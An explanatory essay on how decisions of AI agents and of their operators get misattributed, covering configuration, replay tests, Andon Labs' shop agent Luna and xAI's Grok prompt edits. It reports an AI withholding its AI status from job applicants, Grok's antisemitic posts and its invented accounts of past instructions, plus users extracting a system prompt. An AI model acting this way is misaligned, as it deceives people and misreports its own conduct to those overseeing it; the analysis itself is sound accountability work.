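# Misattributing agency between AI agents and the humans who configure them

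## How people configure an AI agent, and how its decisions are credited to the wrong party

An AI agent is a system that runs on a language model and takes actions through tools over many steps. A shop's agent, for example, can look up an order, check the shop's policy, answer the customer and issue a refund. The agent's operator is the person or firm that sets it up, runs it and can change it. Misattribution happens when people credit or blame the agent for what its operator determined, or the operator for what the agent chose.

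In an invented case, a customer writes to an online shop about a broken kettle, and the shop's AI agent refuses a refund. She tells her friends that "the AI" turned her down. She does not know that a manager rewrote the agent's instructions that morning to allow refunds on opened kitchen goods only with proof that they arrived faulty. The day before, the agent would probably have refunded her. The manager's change is a staff edit, which is a change that the operator's staff make to the agent's set-up, or a message they send it, while it is in service. It is also a hidden edit, because the customer cannot see it.

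### Where people shape an agent

An agent's configuration is everything the operator sets around the model: instructions, memory, tools, permissions, triggers and the choice of model itself. The manager used the most familiar part, the system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the model reads before every exchange and that take precedence over what users type. Editing it requires no retraining or new code, so the agent's behaviour can change as soon as someone saves the text. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) reports that most providers keep their system prompts confidential and that some tell their models not to reveal them. There are decent reasons for this, such as making safeguards harder to get around. Of the 109 users surveyed for the paper, 11.9% did not know that system prompts exist and another 45% only suspected it. Many of them used AI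 daily, so the wider public may well know less. Even a customer who knows about system prompts cannot tell that somebody changed this one at nine o'clock.

Memory is harder to see. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent Claude Code loads two kinds at the start of every session: instructions that people write, and notes that the model writes for itself from users' corrections. OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents, inserts persona, user and memory files into the model's input on every turn, and an operator can swap in a different persona file at that step, according to the *System prompt* page of its documentation. In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) inspected the code of twelve open-source agent projects and found that some store only what the user stated, while others also store the model's own guesses about the user. The replies look alike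 either way. If the shop's agent has a note that this customer "returns a lot", she will at most see its effect, and will never learn whether a clerk or the model wrote it.

Tools and permissions determine what the agent can do. Limits on the agent can be enforced in code, which the model cannot override, or instructed in a prompt, which works only if the model follows it. A refund tool that rejects any payment above $50 is an enforced limit; the sentence "do not refund more than $50" is an instructed one. OpenClaw's *Policy as code* explains that in a read-only session, the program removes its own editing tools from the agent's reach. OpenClaw's developers call the safety text in the system prompt "advisory" and point operators to tool policies and approvals for hard enforcement, though operators can switch those off too. Anthropic makes the same distinction between its instruction files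 and its settings.

A customer cannot tell whether a limit is enforced in code or only written in the prompt. In Feng and colleagues' examples, the assistant Sentient uses code to hold back notifications during quiet hours, while GAIA has only a prompt instruction to stay silent after a mistaken wake-up. Both assistants appear tactful to the customer, but a message that GAIA should have withheld means the model departed from its instructions, while one from Sentient means the developer's check missed a situation.

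Timers and other triggers determine when the agent acts. One project in the same collection runs its model after the user has been silent for a while and sends whatever the model writes, unless the model outputs a specific marker for doing nothing. The recipient sees an unexpected message and may well read it as the agent's initiative, as even some people who built such systems do. In business software, the trigger is often an incoming email or a changed database record. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents thirty widely used agents, six of which can run from such triggers with no human involved during the task.

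The operator can also change the model that runs the agent. Nine of the thirty agents in the index let the customer firm choose among models from different providers. The new model may respond differently to the same instruction, but the shopper still sees the same name and chat window.

Finally, people step in while the agent works. Staff can send it a live message ("this one's a repeat complainer, hold firm"), and the customer sees only the agent's reply. Operators can also require a person to approve certain actions. They can set OpenClaw to always ask a human before running a command, or never to ask. HubSpot's agents for businesses ask for approval by default, but those that start automatically can run without it. So the kettle refusal might have gone out without human review, or a clerk might have clicked "approve". Even then, the clerk might not have checked it, because of automation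 bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own checking or other evidence.

An outsider may not know that an agent is involved. For 21 of the 30 products, Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that the product tells users or third parties by default that they are dealing with AI. In their account of business platforms, insiders also lack information, because the platform company cannot foresee every way a shop will use the agent and the shop cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves.

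### Three questions inside "who decided?"

When the customer asks who decided, she could be asking what caused the refusal. That is a factual question about what would have happened under other conditions. In the invented case, the cause was largely the manager's edit.

She could also be saying who she thinks made the decision. Experiments such as those in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) measure this psychological judgment. The agent is the more obvious candidate because it writes the refusal, often in the first person, and the manager never appears. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews why language has this effect. People ordinarily meet fluent, responsive language only from other people, so they infer a mind behind it, and knowing that it comes from a computer may not stop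 them. Grammar also contributes, since "the AI refused" puts the software in the place of a person who acts.

Knowing what caused an outcome is not enough to determine who must explain it, refund the money or pay damages. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) treats how much a party contributed and who bears responsibility as separate questions. In its example of a web-browsing agent, the platform operator bears responsibility because it failed to enforce limits on where the agent could navigate, and the end user bears almost none. The problem is worse when several agents trigger one another's actions. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a set of case studies of such systems, describes responsibility spreading across owners, users and designers until it is hard to assign clearly.

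A shop may have to answer to a customer for an AI agent's decision even if no manager intervened. Who made the decision and who must answer for it are separate questions. A firm can't conclude that it need not answer for a decision just because the AI produced it, and a critic can't conclude that someone at the firm ordered the decision just because the firm must answer for it.

### Two directions of error

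Operators benefit when customers attribute the operators' decisions to the agent. A manager's unpopular rule looks like the decision of an impersonal system, so customers don't complain to the manager. When the result is good, a company that sells agents benefits if buyers believe the software ran a shop alone, even though staff regularly steered it. Reporters also get a better story.

People make the opposite error when they blame the operator for what the agent chose. Suppose the manager had written only "be alert to fraud", and the agent began refusing everyone who had misspelled their street name. If people accuse the manager of setting that policy, the company that built the model avoids blame and can attribute the episode to poor configuration. The customer may also benefit, since the shop, unlike the agent, can pay compensation. A manager can also get undeserved credit, such as praise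 for a discount scheme that the agent came up with.

Who made the rule matters even when the shop has to pay either way, because the fix is different. A manager who wrote a bad rule can withdraw it. But if the agent made up the rule, deleting what the manager wrote may not help much, and the shop probably needs an enforced limit or a different model.

### The replay test

Both errors concern causes, so an experiment can often expose them. A replay test runs the same situation with and without an edit to see how much the edit changed the decision. In the kettle case, a tester restores the customer's message, the order record, the memory files, the tools and the model version as they were when the agent refused. From that starting point, the tester runs the agent 100 times with the morning's instructions and 100 times with the previous day's.

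Say the agent refuses in 90 of 100 replays with the edit and in 10 of 100 without it. Roughly 10 of the 90 refusals would then have happened anyway, and the other 80 needed the edit:

(0.9 − 0.1) / 0.9 ≈ 0.89

About 89% of the refusals would not have occurred without the edit. If p₁ is the refusal rate with the edit and p₀ the rate without it, this share is (p₁ − p₀) / p₁. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call the underlying quantity the probability of necessity, which is the chance that the outcome would not have occurred without the supposed cause, given that both occurred.

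Reading the transcript is not enough to explain a refusal, because much of what came before the refusal will have had no influence on it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue this in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, against the usual practice of labelling failures after the fact. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) notes that the best language-model judges labelling failures this way on one benchmark picked out the responsible step only about 14% of the time.

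The formula rests on two assumptions. The first is that the two sets of runs differ only in the edit. A shop that compared Monday's refusals with Tuesday's could not assume this, since a wave of after-holiday returns might explain the rise. A replay meets this assumption if the tester replays both versions. Comparing the one real refusal with a batch of new runs would mix the edit's effect with the effect of the rerun itself. *ReplayRCA* (2026) therefore includes a placebo, in which the agent's original action goes through the same restore-and-continue procedure.

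The other assumption is that the edit never prevents a refusal. The manager's rule might well prevent some, because a customer with a photo of the dented box could now get a refund that vaguer rules denied. In that case, the true share of refusals in the first set that needed the edit is somewhere between 89% and 100%. It would be 100% if the edit would have prevented all 10 refusals in the second set, since none of the 90 in the first set would then have happened without it.

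Averages over different customers can mislead much more badly. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) contains an example that is easy to adapt to refunds. Suppose an edit raises refusals from 10% to 40% in one group of customers and cuts them from 80% to 10% in another group of equal size. The overall rate falls from 45% to 25%, so the edit looks harmless. Yet at least three quarters of the refusals in the first group would not have happened without it, so the tester should replay the disputed case itself.

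Even if the 89% is accurate, it measures only the edit's effect, not what the manager meant by it. "Be alert to fraud" could score as high as "refuse" if the model took the hint too far. One way to tell these cases apart is to keep the edit and swap the model, as Shah's replay method allows. If other models given the same vague sentence mostly pay the refund, the first model's refusals were largely due to how it interpreted the sentence.

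### Randomness, joint causes and missing logs

A language model picks its words partly at random, so a single replay is weak evidence. With 100 runs in each set, the usual 95% interval around the 89% is roughly 80% to 94%. With ten runs in each, and nine refusals in one set and one in the other, it is about 28% to 98%. Testers can't always turn the randomness off. Shah explains that models on a provider's servers vary even at the setting meant to make them repeatable, partly because the arithmetic depends on how many requests the servers process together.

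Randomness also makes it unclear what "would have happened" means. Tian and Pearl's formula assumes that each situation has a fixed, if unknown, answer to what the agent would have done without the edit. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) studies mechanisms that remain random even once every cause is in place. On that account, with no hidden factors, removing the edit means a fresh draw. The agent pays in 90 of 100 runs without the edit, so the answer is 90% instead of 89%. That gap is trivial, but it can be much larger. If an edit does nothing and the agent refuses in 50% of runs with or without it, Tian and Pearl's formula gives 0%, while the fresh-draw account gives 50% because the new draw might have gone the other way. Published replay results should therefore include both refusal rates beside the share.

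The arithmetic also fails when causes act jointly. Suppose the agent refuses only when it has both the manager's new rule and the memory note about frequent returns. Removing either one stops the refusals, so each appears fully responsible and the shares add up to 200%. Shah solves this with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that adds the causes in every possible order and averages the difference each one makes. It gives the rule and the note half each. In an artificial test with two joint causes, his program assigned them 0.44 and 0.45, close to the even split he had built in. This is a fair check of the method, but real agents are far more complex, and his demonstrations used mock tools with no real side effects.

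All of this depends on someone having kept records, and even near-complete records can fail. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved snapshots of a simulated agent environment at 24 points, restored them and compared the results with the original run. The restored copies always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position of the random-number generator, and restoring it removed every mismatch. The experiment used no language model and the final outcomes did not change, so it is better evidence that small gaps in records can matter than of how often replays mislead.

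Even with full records, analysts have to agree on what counts as the cause. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, ran two defensible methods on the same artificial four-step process, and they identified different steps as the cause in 52 of 60 runs. One method looked for the last point at which the outcome could still change, while the other looked for the step whose own action made the difference. In the kettle example, one method could pick the step that sends the refusal and the other could pick the earlier step that looks up the policy.

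The shop can run such a test if it saved the old instructions, the memory files and the model version, but the customer has only the refusal message. Outside a shop, an agent may appear on a website or in an inbox without any firm's name, and people often cannot find out whose agent it is. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes this as the missing link between harmful behaviour and the operator in control.

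## The AI shop manager that fired a worker after staff prompted it

Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, tests AI agents by giving them real businesses to run, and it has been unusually open about how its staff steer them. On August 14, 2026, it announced that Luna, the agent that manages its shop, had fired a human employee. It admitted in the same announcement that staff had to remind Luna to act, but most headlines mentioned only the firing.

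### What the lab supplied and what Luna chose

When Andon Market opened in April 2026, SFist (2026) reported that the lab had signed a three-year lease in the Cow Hollow neighbourhood, given its agent, Luna, a corporate card and told it to create a shop for under $100,000 and turn a profit. The founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, said they didn't expect the shop to make much money. Luna also had access to the internet, email, a phone line and the shop's security cameras, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*.

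Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and commissioned a mural. It advertised jobs on the recruitment site Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them work after one call of five to fifteen minutes. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* says "No human made those decisions", which seems fair for the shelves and the staff rota. But people had already settled the lease, the budget, the tools and the goal.

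The workers' legal employer has always been Andon Labs, not Luna, and they have guaranteed pay and full legal protections. Fortune (2026) quotes the lab's promise that "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", followed by "For now." Petersson said the lab would step in if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision. Luna once approved a seven-day working week that may have broken Californian labour law. TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising an article in The Decoder, points out that Andon Labs, as the employer, would bear any liability.

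The shop's publicity gives a different impression. Andon Market describes itself on its website as an "AI-owned boutique", with a motto signed "Luna, Owner". Thirteen days after the opening, a user of the programmers' forum Hacker News asked for logs separating human decisions from AI ones. Luna replied in Andon Market's post *On Running a Real Business* that it made dozens of decisions a day, most without human input, and that if the store failed, it would be Luna that had failed, "not a team of engineers pulling levers behind a curtain".

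The post is weak evidence. The forum user had asked for logs and got a description. Luna gave examples, such as ordering tinned seafood and changing the rota without prior human approval, and said it took broken tools and strategic doubts to "the Board", apparently the lab's staff. But a model has access only to what is in its training, input and memory. If someone at the lab had rewritten Luna's instructions overnight, Luna would have seen only the new version, with no sign of the change, so it could have sincerely denied that humans were steering it and been wrong.

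Luna sometimes chose not to tell job applicants that it was an AI unless they asked. It explained that being AI-operated was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing", because doing so would confuse candidates and put good ones off. The lab's launch post, as summarised in daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, also treats this as the agent's choice, and no account mentions an instruction to conceal it. An applicant who accused Andon Labs of ordering the concealment would therefore probably be wrong. She could still fairly complain that the lab allowed it, since the lab could have prevented it by requiring a fixed disclosure in every job advert.

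### How the dismissal came about

Luna wrote an employee handbook six days before it made the hire. Under it, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness after that could lead to dismissal. The handbook then "disappeared" from Luna's memory, as the lab put it. The text must still have existed somewhere, because Luna found it when staff told it to search. Presumably, the step that puts stored notes in front of the model failed. That step is part of the agent's configuration, so the months of leniency may have been due as much to how the lab set up the memory as to any judgment by Luna.

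The worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts and once, while working alone, opened the shop 68 minutes late. Luna logged only six of the 17. It told the worker not to worry too much about lateness, according to the Chinese technology outlet 快科技's *全球首例AI老板炒员工真相* (2026). *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) describes a snack run on the company card that the worker made even though Luna had approved it and then called it off. On another occasion, the worker announced a trip to the store, and Luna wrote "STOP" because nobody else was there to watch the shop.

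It is unclear whether Luna had disciplined the worker before staff intervened. The Next Web describes months of escalating warnings and extra training. But TechFeed mentions an earlier post in which the lab said that Luna and Mona, the lab's agent at a Stockholm café, had issued no warnings for 27 unexcused late arrivals. The two accounts may cover different periods or rely on different definitions of a warning.

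After weeks or months of this, depending on the account, staff stepped in. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* quotes them asking Luna for "a deep memory search" to find the guidelines, and to think about whether the worker was "really the right fit". TechFeed describes a more leading request, in which staff asked Luna to look for the handbook and for grounds for dismissal.

Luna found its rules but still recommended a warning rather than dismissal. The warning was written according to 快科技, and only verbal according to TechFeed. Staff then sent a follow-up in which, according to TechFeed, a researcher pointed out that several formal conversations had already taken place, including a written warning. Luna reviewed the full record, listed the lateness, the card purchases, the ignored instructions and the general unreliability, and recommended dismissal. It also offered the alternative of a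 final written warning with a two-week improvement plan.

People at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried out the dismissal, apparently in July. According to Pirate Wires (2026), Luna had advised that a conversation would be best, which meant a human would do it. In Barmann's account, however, Luna informed the worker and the other staff.

It matters which message contained the question about fit. 快科技 places it in the opening request, which would mean that Luna had already read it when it proposed only a warning. The follow-up then changed the recommendation, largely by supplying the fact that there had been earlier warnings, if TechFeed describes it correctly. Luna's own policy allowed dismissal once warnings had failed, so that fact would lead to dismissal without much pressure from staff. The Star's quotation leaves the order open, however. If staff asked whether the worker was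 "really the right fit" only after seeing the mild recommendation, they were signalling that they wanted a different answer, since managers rarely ask that about someone they hope to keep.

The human review may not have been much of a check either. Petersson later said that a human manager "would have fired this person much earlier". If the reviewers already thought so when the recommendation arrived, they had little reason to prefer the improvement plan, although Luna had presented it to them. Whether such a review is real or a formality also matters under EU rules on automated decisions.

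### Three models under one name

Reports differ on which version of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, recommended the dismissal. The Next Web names Claude Sonnet 4.6, while The Star and TechFeed name Claude Opus 4.8. The most likely explanation is that both models ran Luna at different times. SFist had named Sonnet 4.6 when the shop opened, and The Next Web may have repeated that older information. By December the lab had apparently switched again. A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* shows the tablet on the shop counter identifying Luna as Claude Fable 5.2.

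So Opus 4.8 is the best-supported answer, and Luna has probably run on three models in eight months. None of the reports gives the date of the switch to Opus 4.8. The model that let the lateness pass in spring may not have been the one that recommended dismissal in summer, so the upgrade could explain some of the change that everyone attributes to the reminder.

Andon Labs had made this kind of change before. In Project Vend, an earlier experiment with Anthropic, an agent called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's offices and did badly at first. Anthropic reports that the shop did better in the second phase, after the partners moved Claudius to newer models, rewrote its instructions and gave it new tools. Anyone who heard only that Claudius had become a better shopkeeper would have credited the agent with improvements its operators had made.

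### How the nudge dropped out of the story

The lab tweeted that, for the first time it knew of, "an AI boss has fired a human employee". In its blog post, the lab called this a single event, and "admittedly one where we had to remind her to act". Pirate Wires quotes another line, "Luna needed a nudge from us".

TIME titled its exclusive *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026). That title moves the credit one step further from Andon Labs, to a model that Anthropic also supplies to other firms. The model had no authority over anyone's job until the lab put it in a shop. Others followed with *AI boss fires first human worker in San Francisco* (Mullick, 2026) and *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey). In China, 新浪网's *首个被AI老板开除的人类员工是谁？* (2026) called it the first known dismissal that a language model had made "independently"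 as a manager.

The reporters generally had the facts. Pandey's summary explains that humans reviewed and carried out the decision. The headline of Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers* says the agent "decided to fire one", but the text covers the reminder, the milder first recommendation and the human review. 新浪网's *AI公司Andon Labs的AI老板Luna解雇迟到17次员工* (2026), published a day after the same Chinese portal's "independently" article, noted that a human team had carried out the dismissal. Some outlets mentioned the intervention in their headlines. 快科技's says that the AI recommended dismissal only after humans urged it to, and The Next Web's adds that someone first had to remind Luna of its own rules. A headline such as "AI lab fires late worker after prompting its agent twice" would have been accurate, though fewer people would probably have shared it.

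The shorter account, in which the AI fired the worker, continued to circulate. Employment Practices Solutions' *What Happens When AI is in Charge?* (2026), an August notice for employers, mentions the vanished handbook but describes Claude as firing the worker. In December, KQED's introduction still said that "an AI fired a human for the first time".

The story also reached a database that people may consult long after the news has faded. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects news about AI incidents and uses AI to write the entries. The full title of the OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* includes the words "Leading to Financial Losses", which suggests that the dismissal cost the shop money, but nothing in the entry connects the two. The entry classifies the case as an incident because the AI's decisions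 "directly led to significant financial harm to the store", and it mentions human involvement in the dismissal only in a clause beginning with "Although". Yet the founders had said from the start that they did not expect the shop to be lucrative, and they were the ones who took on three years of rent. The monitor carries a disclaimer that its entries should not be treated as the OECD's official views, but someone counting incidents by cause would still attribute this one to the AI.

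An earlier entry, the OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), lists monitoring workers among the system's direct harms. Luna watched the staff, but only because the lab had connected it to the cameras.

Left alone, Luna excused nearly everything, and the pressure to dismiss the worker came from people. Petersson worries that developers increasingly train models to be "more ruthless", and the headlines fit that fear better than the case itself, which mostly suggests the opposite. An employer who read only the headlines might guard against a harsh agent and overlook the human manager who keeps asking it to reconsider.

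### What the seven-model rerun can tell

According to TechFeed, Andon Labs tested how much the model mattered by replaying the scenario three times on each of seven AI models. Four of them recommended dismissal every time, and GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, never did. When someone on X predicted that the older GPT-4o would not fire the worker either, the lab tested that model and got a dismissal in 20% of runs. The lab concluded that the most advanced models would have made the same decision as Luna and that weaker ones would have hesitated more.

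The lab's replay resembles a replay test, which compares runs with and without the staff edit. But TechFeed says only that the lab replayed the same scenario, not whether the staff's messages were still in it, and the result supports quite different conclusions depending on whether they were.

If the messages stayed in every run, the experiment measures how different models respond to them, but not how much they contribute to a model's decision to recommend dismissal. A model that recommends dismissal in all its runs with the messages might do so in only 10% of runs without them, in which case the messages account for 90% of its dismissals, or in 90% of runs, in which case they account for 10%. The rerun would produce the same results in both cases. It would still show that the messages alone did not determine the answer, because GPT-5.6 Terra received them and recommended something else.

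If the lab took the messages out, agreement among the stronger models is much better evidence for its view. It would mean that the models favoured dismissal on the record alone, and that the staff had only hastened a conclusion Luna would have reached once it looked. But a replay that starts by giving the model the worker's file and asking what to do is already a prompt, and Luna had gone months without considering that question. To find out whether it would have done so unprompted, the lab would need to restart the agent weeks earlier, with the handbook still missing from its working memory, and let the late shifts accumulate without comment. That would require a simulated worker and a lot of time.

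A simpler experiment could at least separate the effects of the two messages. It would run the case with neither message, with only the handbook request, with only the follow-up, and with both. A model may change its answer simply because someone has questioned it, so further runs could replace the follow-up with a message that adds no information, such as "please check your recommendation once more". If that message produced as many dismissals as the real follow-up, the content of the follow-up would hardly have mattered.

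Three runs per model are also very few. Using the usual 95% confidence interval, a model that recommended dismissal in all three runs could have a true rate anywhere from 29% to 100%, and one that never did could have a true rate from 0% to 71%. Even GPT-5.6 Terra's refusal could be luck. If all seven models had the same two-in-three chance of recommending dismissal, at least one of them would score zero out of three about 23% of the time. The claim that stronger models fire more readily may well be true, but testing it would take more runs.

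The lab's hiring experiments come closer to comparing decisions with and without staff input. Luna wanted to replace the dismissed worker with an applicant who had changed jobs often and, Barmann adds, had missed the first interview. In all 21 replays across the models, the recommendation was to hire this person. After staff brought up the dismissed worker's behaviour again, 18 of the 21 (86%) switched to checking references first. The lab also didn't test a neutral message here, so some of the effect may come from being questioned at all. Still, the result makes it more plausible that a few sentences from staff could turn a warning into a dismissal.

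The effect did not last. Luna could not reach any of the applicant's references but held a paid trial shift anyway and again recommended hiring. The agent also recommended hiring in 17 of the 21 replays. Andon Labs finally required at least one reference to check out. None did, and the applicant did not get the job. If the applicant had complained that an AI turned them down, they would have been wrong, because the agent recommended hiring them and the operator's rule prevented it.

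### The lab's side

The public knows about the messages that changed Luna's attitude, the missing handbook and the milder first recommendation because Andon Labs published all this itself. The worker might have noticed the sudden change in Luna's attitude, but nobody outside the lab could have seen the messages. The lab could easily have misled people about who made the decision but did not, although the claim it put first was the one most likely to mislead.

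The lab did have an interest in that claim. Barmann calls the shop a marketing tool and admits that covering it helps the lab. The founders told Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) that they have no plans for a chain of AI-run shops and are doing this because "we believe this future is coming regardless". Both accounts can be true, since a lab that wants to warn people about AI bosses needs attention about as much as one that wants customers.

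Luna's mistakes are better evidence of its independence than its blog post is, because engineers who were controlling it all day would surely have intervened in some of these cases. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the 999 spares on the shop floor. It tried to hire a painter based in Afghanistan for the shopfront. The day after opening, it lost the staff rota and emailed every employee asking someone to come in. When two visitors from a Boston hospital tried to buy mugs in June, Luna was offline and the employee on duty had no authority to take payment. The purchase took about two weeks of emails, and the mugs arrived broken.

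A co-worker of the dismissed employee gave Pirate Wires a similar account, calling the job the easiest he had ever had and his manager "a damn near non-entity". That fits an agent that buys stock and answers emails on its own but rarely manages people unless someone tells it to.

The Next Web goes further and claims that every consequential decision so far has followed a human prompt. This is true of the dismissal but too strong as a general rule. Luna also made hiring decisions that were consequential for the applicants, choosing the shop's first employees and turning down computer science students for lack of retail experience. As far as any report shows, the lab had given Luna no instruction more specific than to open a shop and make a profit.

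## Grok and the prompt changes made by xAI staff

Andon Labs told the public about its messages to Luna. Three times in 2025, users noticed something wrong with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, and the company explained itself afterwards. On Musk's social network X, people tag Grok under a post to ask whether a claim is true, and it looks for material and publishes a reply. xAI both trains the model and operates the bot, so it can't share the blame with an outside supplier.

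### February: sources to ignore

Soon after xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, X users asked it to name the platform's biggest spreader of disinformation and to show the instructions behind its answer. *Is AI chatbot Grok censoring criticism of Elon Musk and Donald Trump?* (Gwyn Jones, 2025) describes a conversation in which Grok called Musk "a notable contender" and revealed an instruction to "ignore all sources" saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Users took the instruction as censorship on behalf of Musk, the owner.

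Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, confirmed on February 23 that the instruction had existed and said the company had removed it once users complained, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025). Users reported the instruction and xAI removed it on the same day, but it is unclear how long it had been in the prompt before anyone noticed.

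Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that Babuschkin blamed a former OpenAI employee who had made the change without asking anyone and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". Babuschkin said that the employee kept the job, that Musk was not involved, and that "the system is working as it should". By this last remark he probably meant that users could catch the edit because xAI did not hide its prompts. Still, one person had been able to make a public chatbot protect its owner without needing anyone else's approval.

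### May: "white genocide" in replies about baseball

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot on X. For several hours that day, people who asked about a baseball player's pay or HBO's name changes got replies about "white genocide" in South Africa, a baseless claim that Musk had often promoted. When users objected, Grok apologised but returned to the subject in the same reply.

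AI researchers suspected the system prompt almost immediately. Matthew Guzdial of the University of Alberta suggested that xAI might be adding text on the topic before what users typed, according to the newsletter The Present Age. Many others suspected Musk. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* notes that he repeated his claims about South Africa the day after the incident, and that xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day.

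xAI then announced that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to "provide a specific response on a political topic", against company policy. It did not release the wording or say who was responsible. Grok was apparently back to normal on the topic the next day, although on May 15 it also told a user that it was "skeptical" that the Nazis had murdered six million Jews. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that this was a side effect, since the edit reportedly told Grok to distrust mainstream accounts in general.

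### July: two sets of instructions

On July 4, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". That weekend the company added lines to its published prompt telling Grok to assume that the media's subjective viewpoints were biased and to "not shy away from" politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported the change on the morning of July 8, when users were already complaining of a turn to the right.

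That day Grok called itself "MechaHitler", after a video-game character, insinuated that people with Jewish surnames were behind anti-white activism, and named Adolf Hitler as the man to deal with it. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) traces the behaviour to the weekend's edit, as most people did, and reports that xAI removed the line about political incorrectness that Tuesday. Musk instead attributed it to users, writing the next day that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

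xAI's full explanation, late on July 11, was different again. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company blamed an update to "an upstream code path", apparently software that prepares the bot's input before the model reads it. The update went live around 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 and brought back a set of discarded instructions. These told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", that it should reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and that it should reply "just like a human". It ran for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. That puts the shutdown at about 6 p.m. on the East Coast, which is when, according to Czopek (2025) of the fact-checking site PolitiFact, the Grok account first called the posts an error.

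This time xAI blamed code rather than a person. But the change was still a staff edit, even if nobody intended its effect, because somebody at the company had presumably written those old lines, and somebody released the update that restored them.

The company says it found the harmful lines through "ablations", removing parts of the instructions and testing what changed. That is close to a replay test and much better evidence than xAI offered in February or May, though the results of the runs would make it stronger. The timing also supports xAI's account, because the worst posts came after the old lines returned. But both those lines and the weekend's edit were active on the night of July 7, and they may have acted jointly. xAI evidently did not think the published line was the main cause, because it restored a very similar one within a week, on July 12 according to Neumann and colleagues.

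### How much the prompt explains

Some experts doubt that a few sentences in a system prompt are the real cause of Grok's posts. Tufekci, in *'Garbage in, garbage out' behind AI's Nazi meltdown*, argues that companies can use system prompts to nudge a model but not to control it. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that the posts didn't surprise him, because companies first train these models on unfiltered text from the internet. Grok's training also included posts from X. xAI shaped later stages of training too. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* cites internal documents, seen by Business Insider, in which xAI told its data labellers to flag "woke ideology".

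The New York Times ran something close to a replay test. It put 41 political questions from a survey to Grok through the developer API, using system prompts from different dates, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. Asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to say under the May 16 prompt and named the left under the July 6 prompt. By July 11, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, but about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A business version of Grok, which lacked these editorial instructions, gave more neutral answers.

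So the prompt had a large effect, and xAI could not fully control its direction. The test isolates the prompt only if the model stayed the same throughout, and it may have changed because xAI released Grok 4 on July 9. The test is also weak evidence about the Hitler posts, which depended on old instructions and on hostile threads that Grok was supposed to match in tone. Running other companies' models on the same instructions and threads would show how much Grok's training contributed to those posts.

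The February case also suggests that xAI had ways to control Grok besides the prompt. When Gwyn Jones tested Grok in early March, it again named Musk as the biggest spreader of disinformation. The Decoder describes tests from April in which it no longer did, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. Further training or a filter outside the model could explain this. When someone asked for openness about such controls as well, Babuschkin replied "Good point".

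xAI both trained Grok and wrote its prompt, so it remains responsible even if training mattered more than the prompt. The distinction matters mostly for fixing the problem, because staff can restore a prompt in minutes, while a habit learned in training may come back under the next badly worded instruction.

### Asking Grok what happened

Users and reporters kept asking Grok to explain its behavior. Grok can sometimes reproduce its current system prompt correctly, as it did in February. But like Luna, it cannot see earlier versions of the prompt, and a language model that lacks the answer may well invent a plausible one.

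After xAI had removed the February instruction from Grok's prompt, Gwyn Jones asked Grok whether it had ever received a similar one. Grok denied it, then called the episode "a blip". Since Grok could no longer see the instruction, its answer was at best based on news reports about itself.

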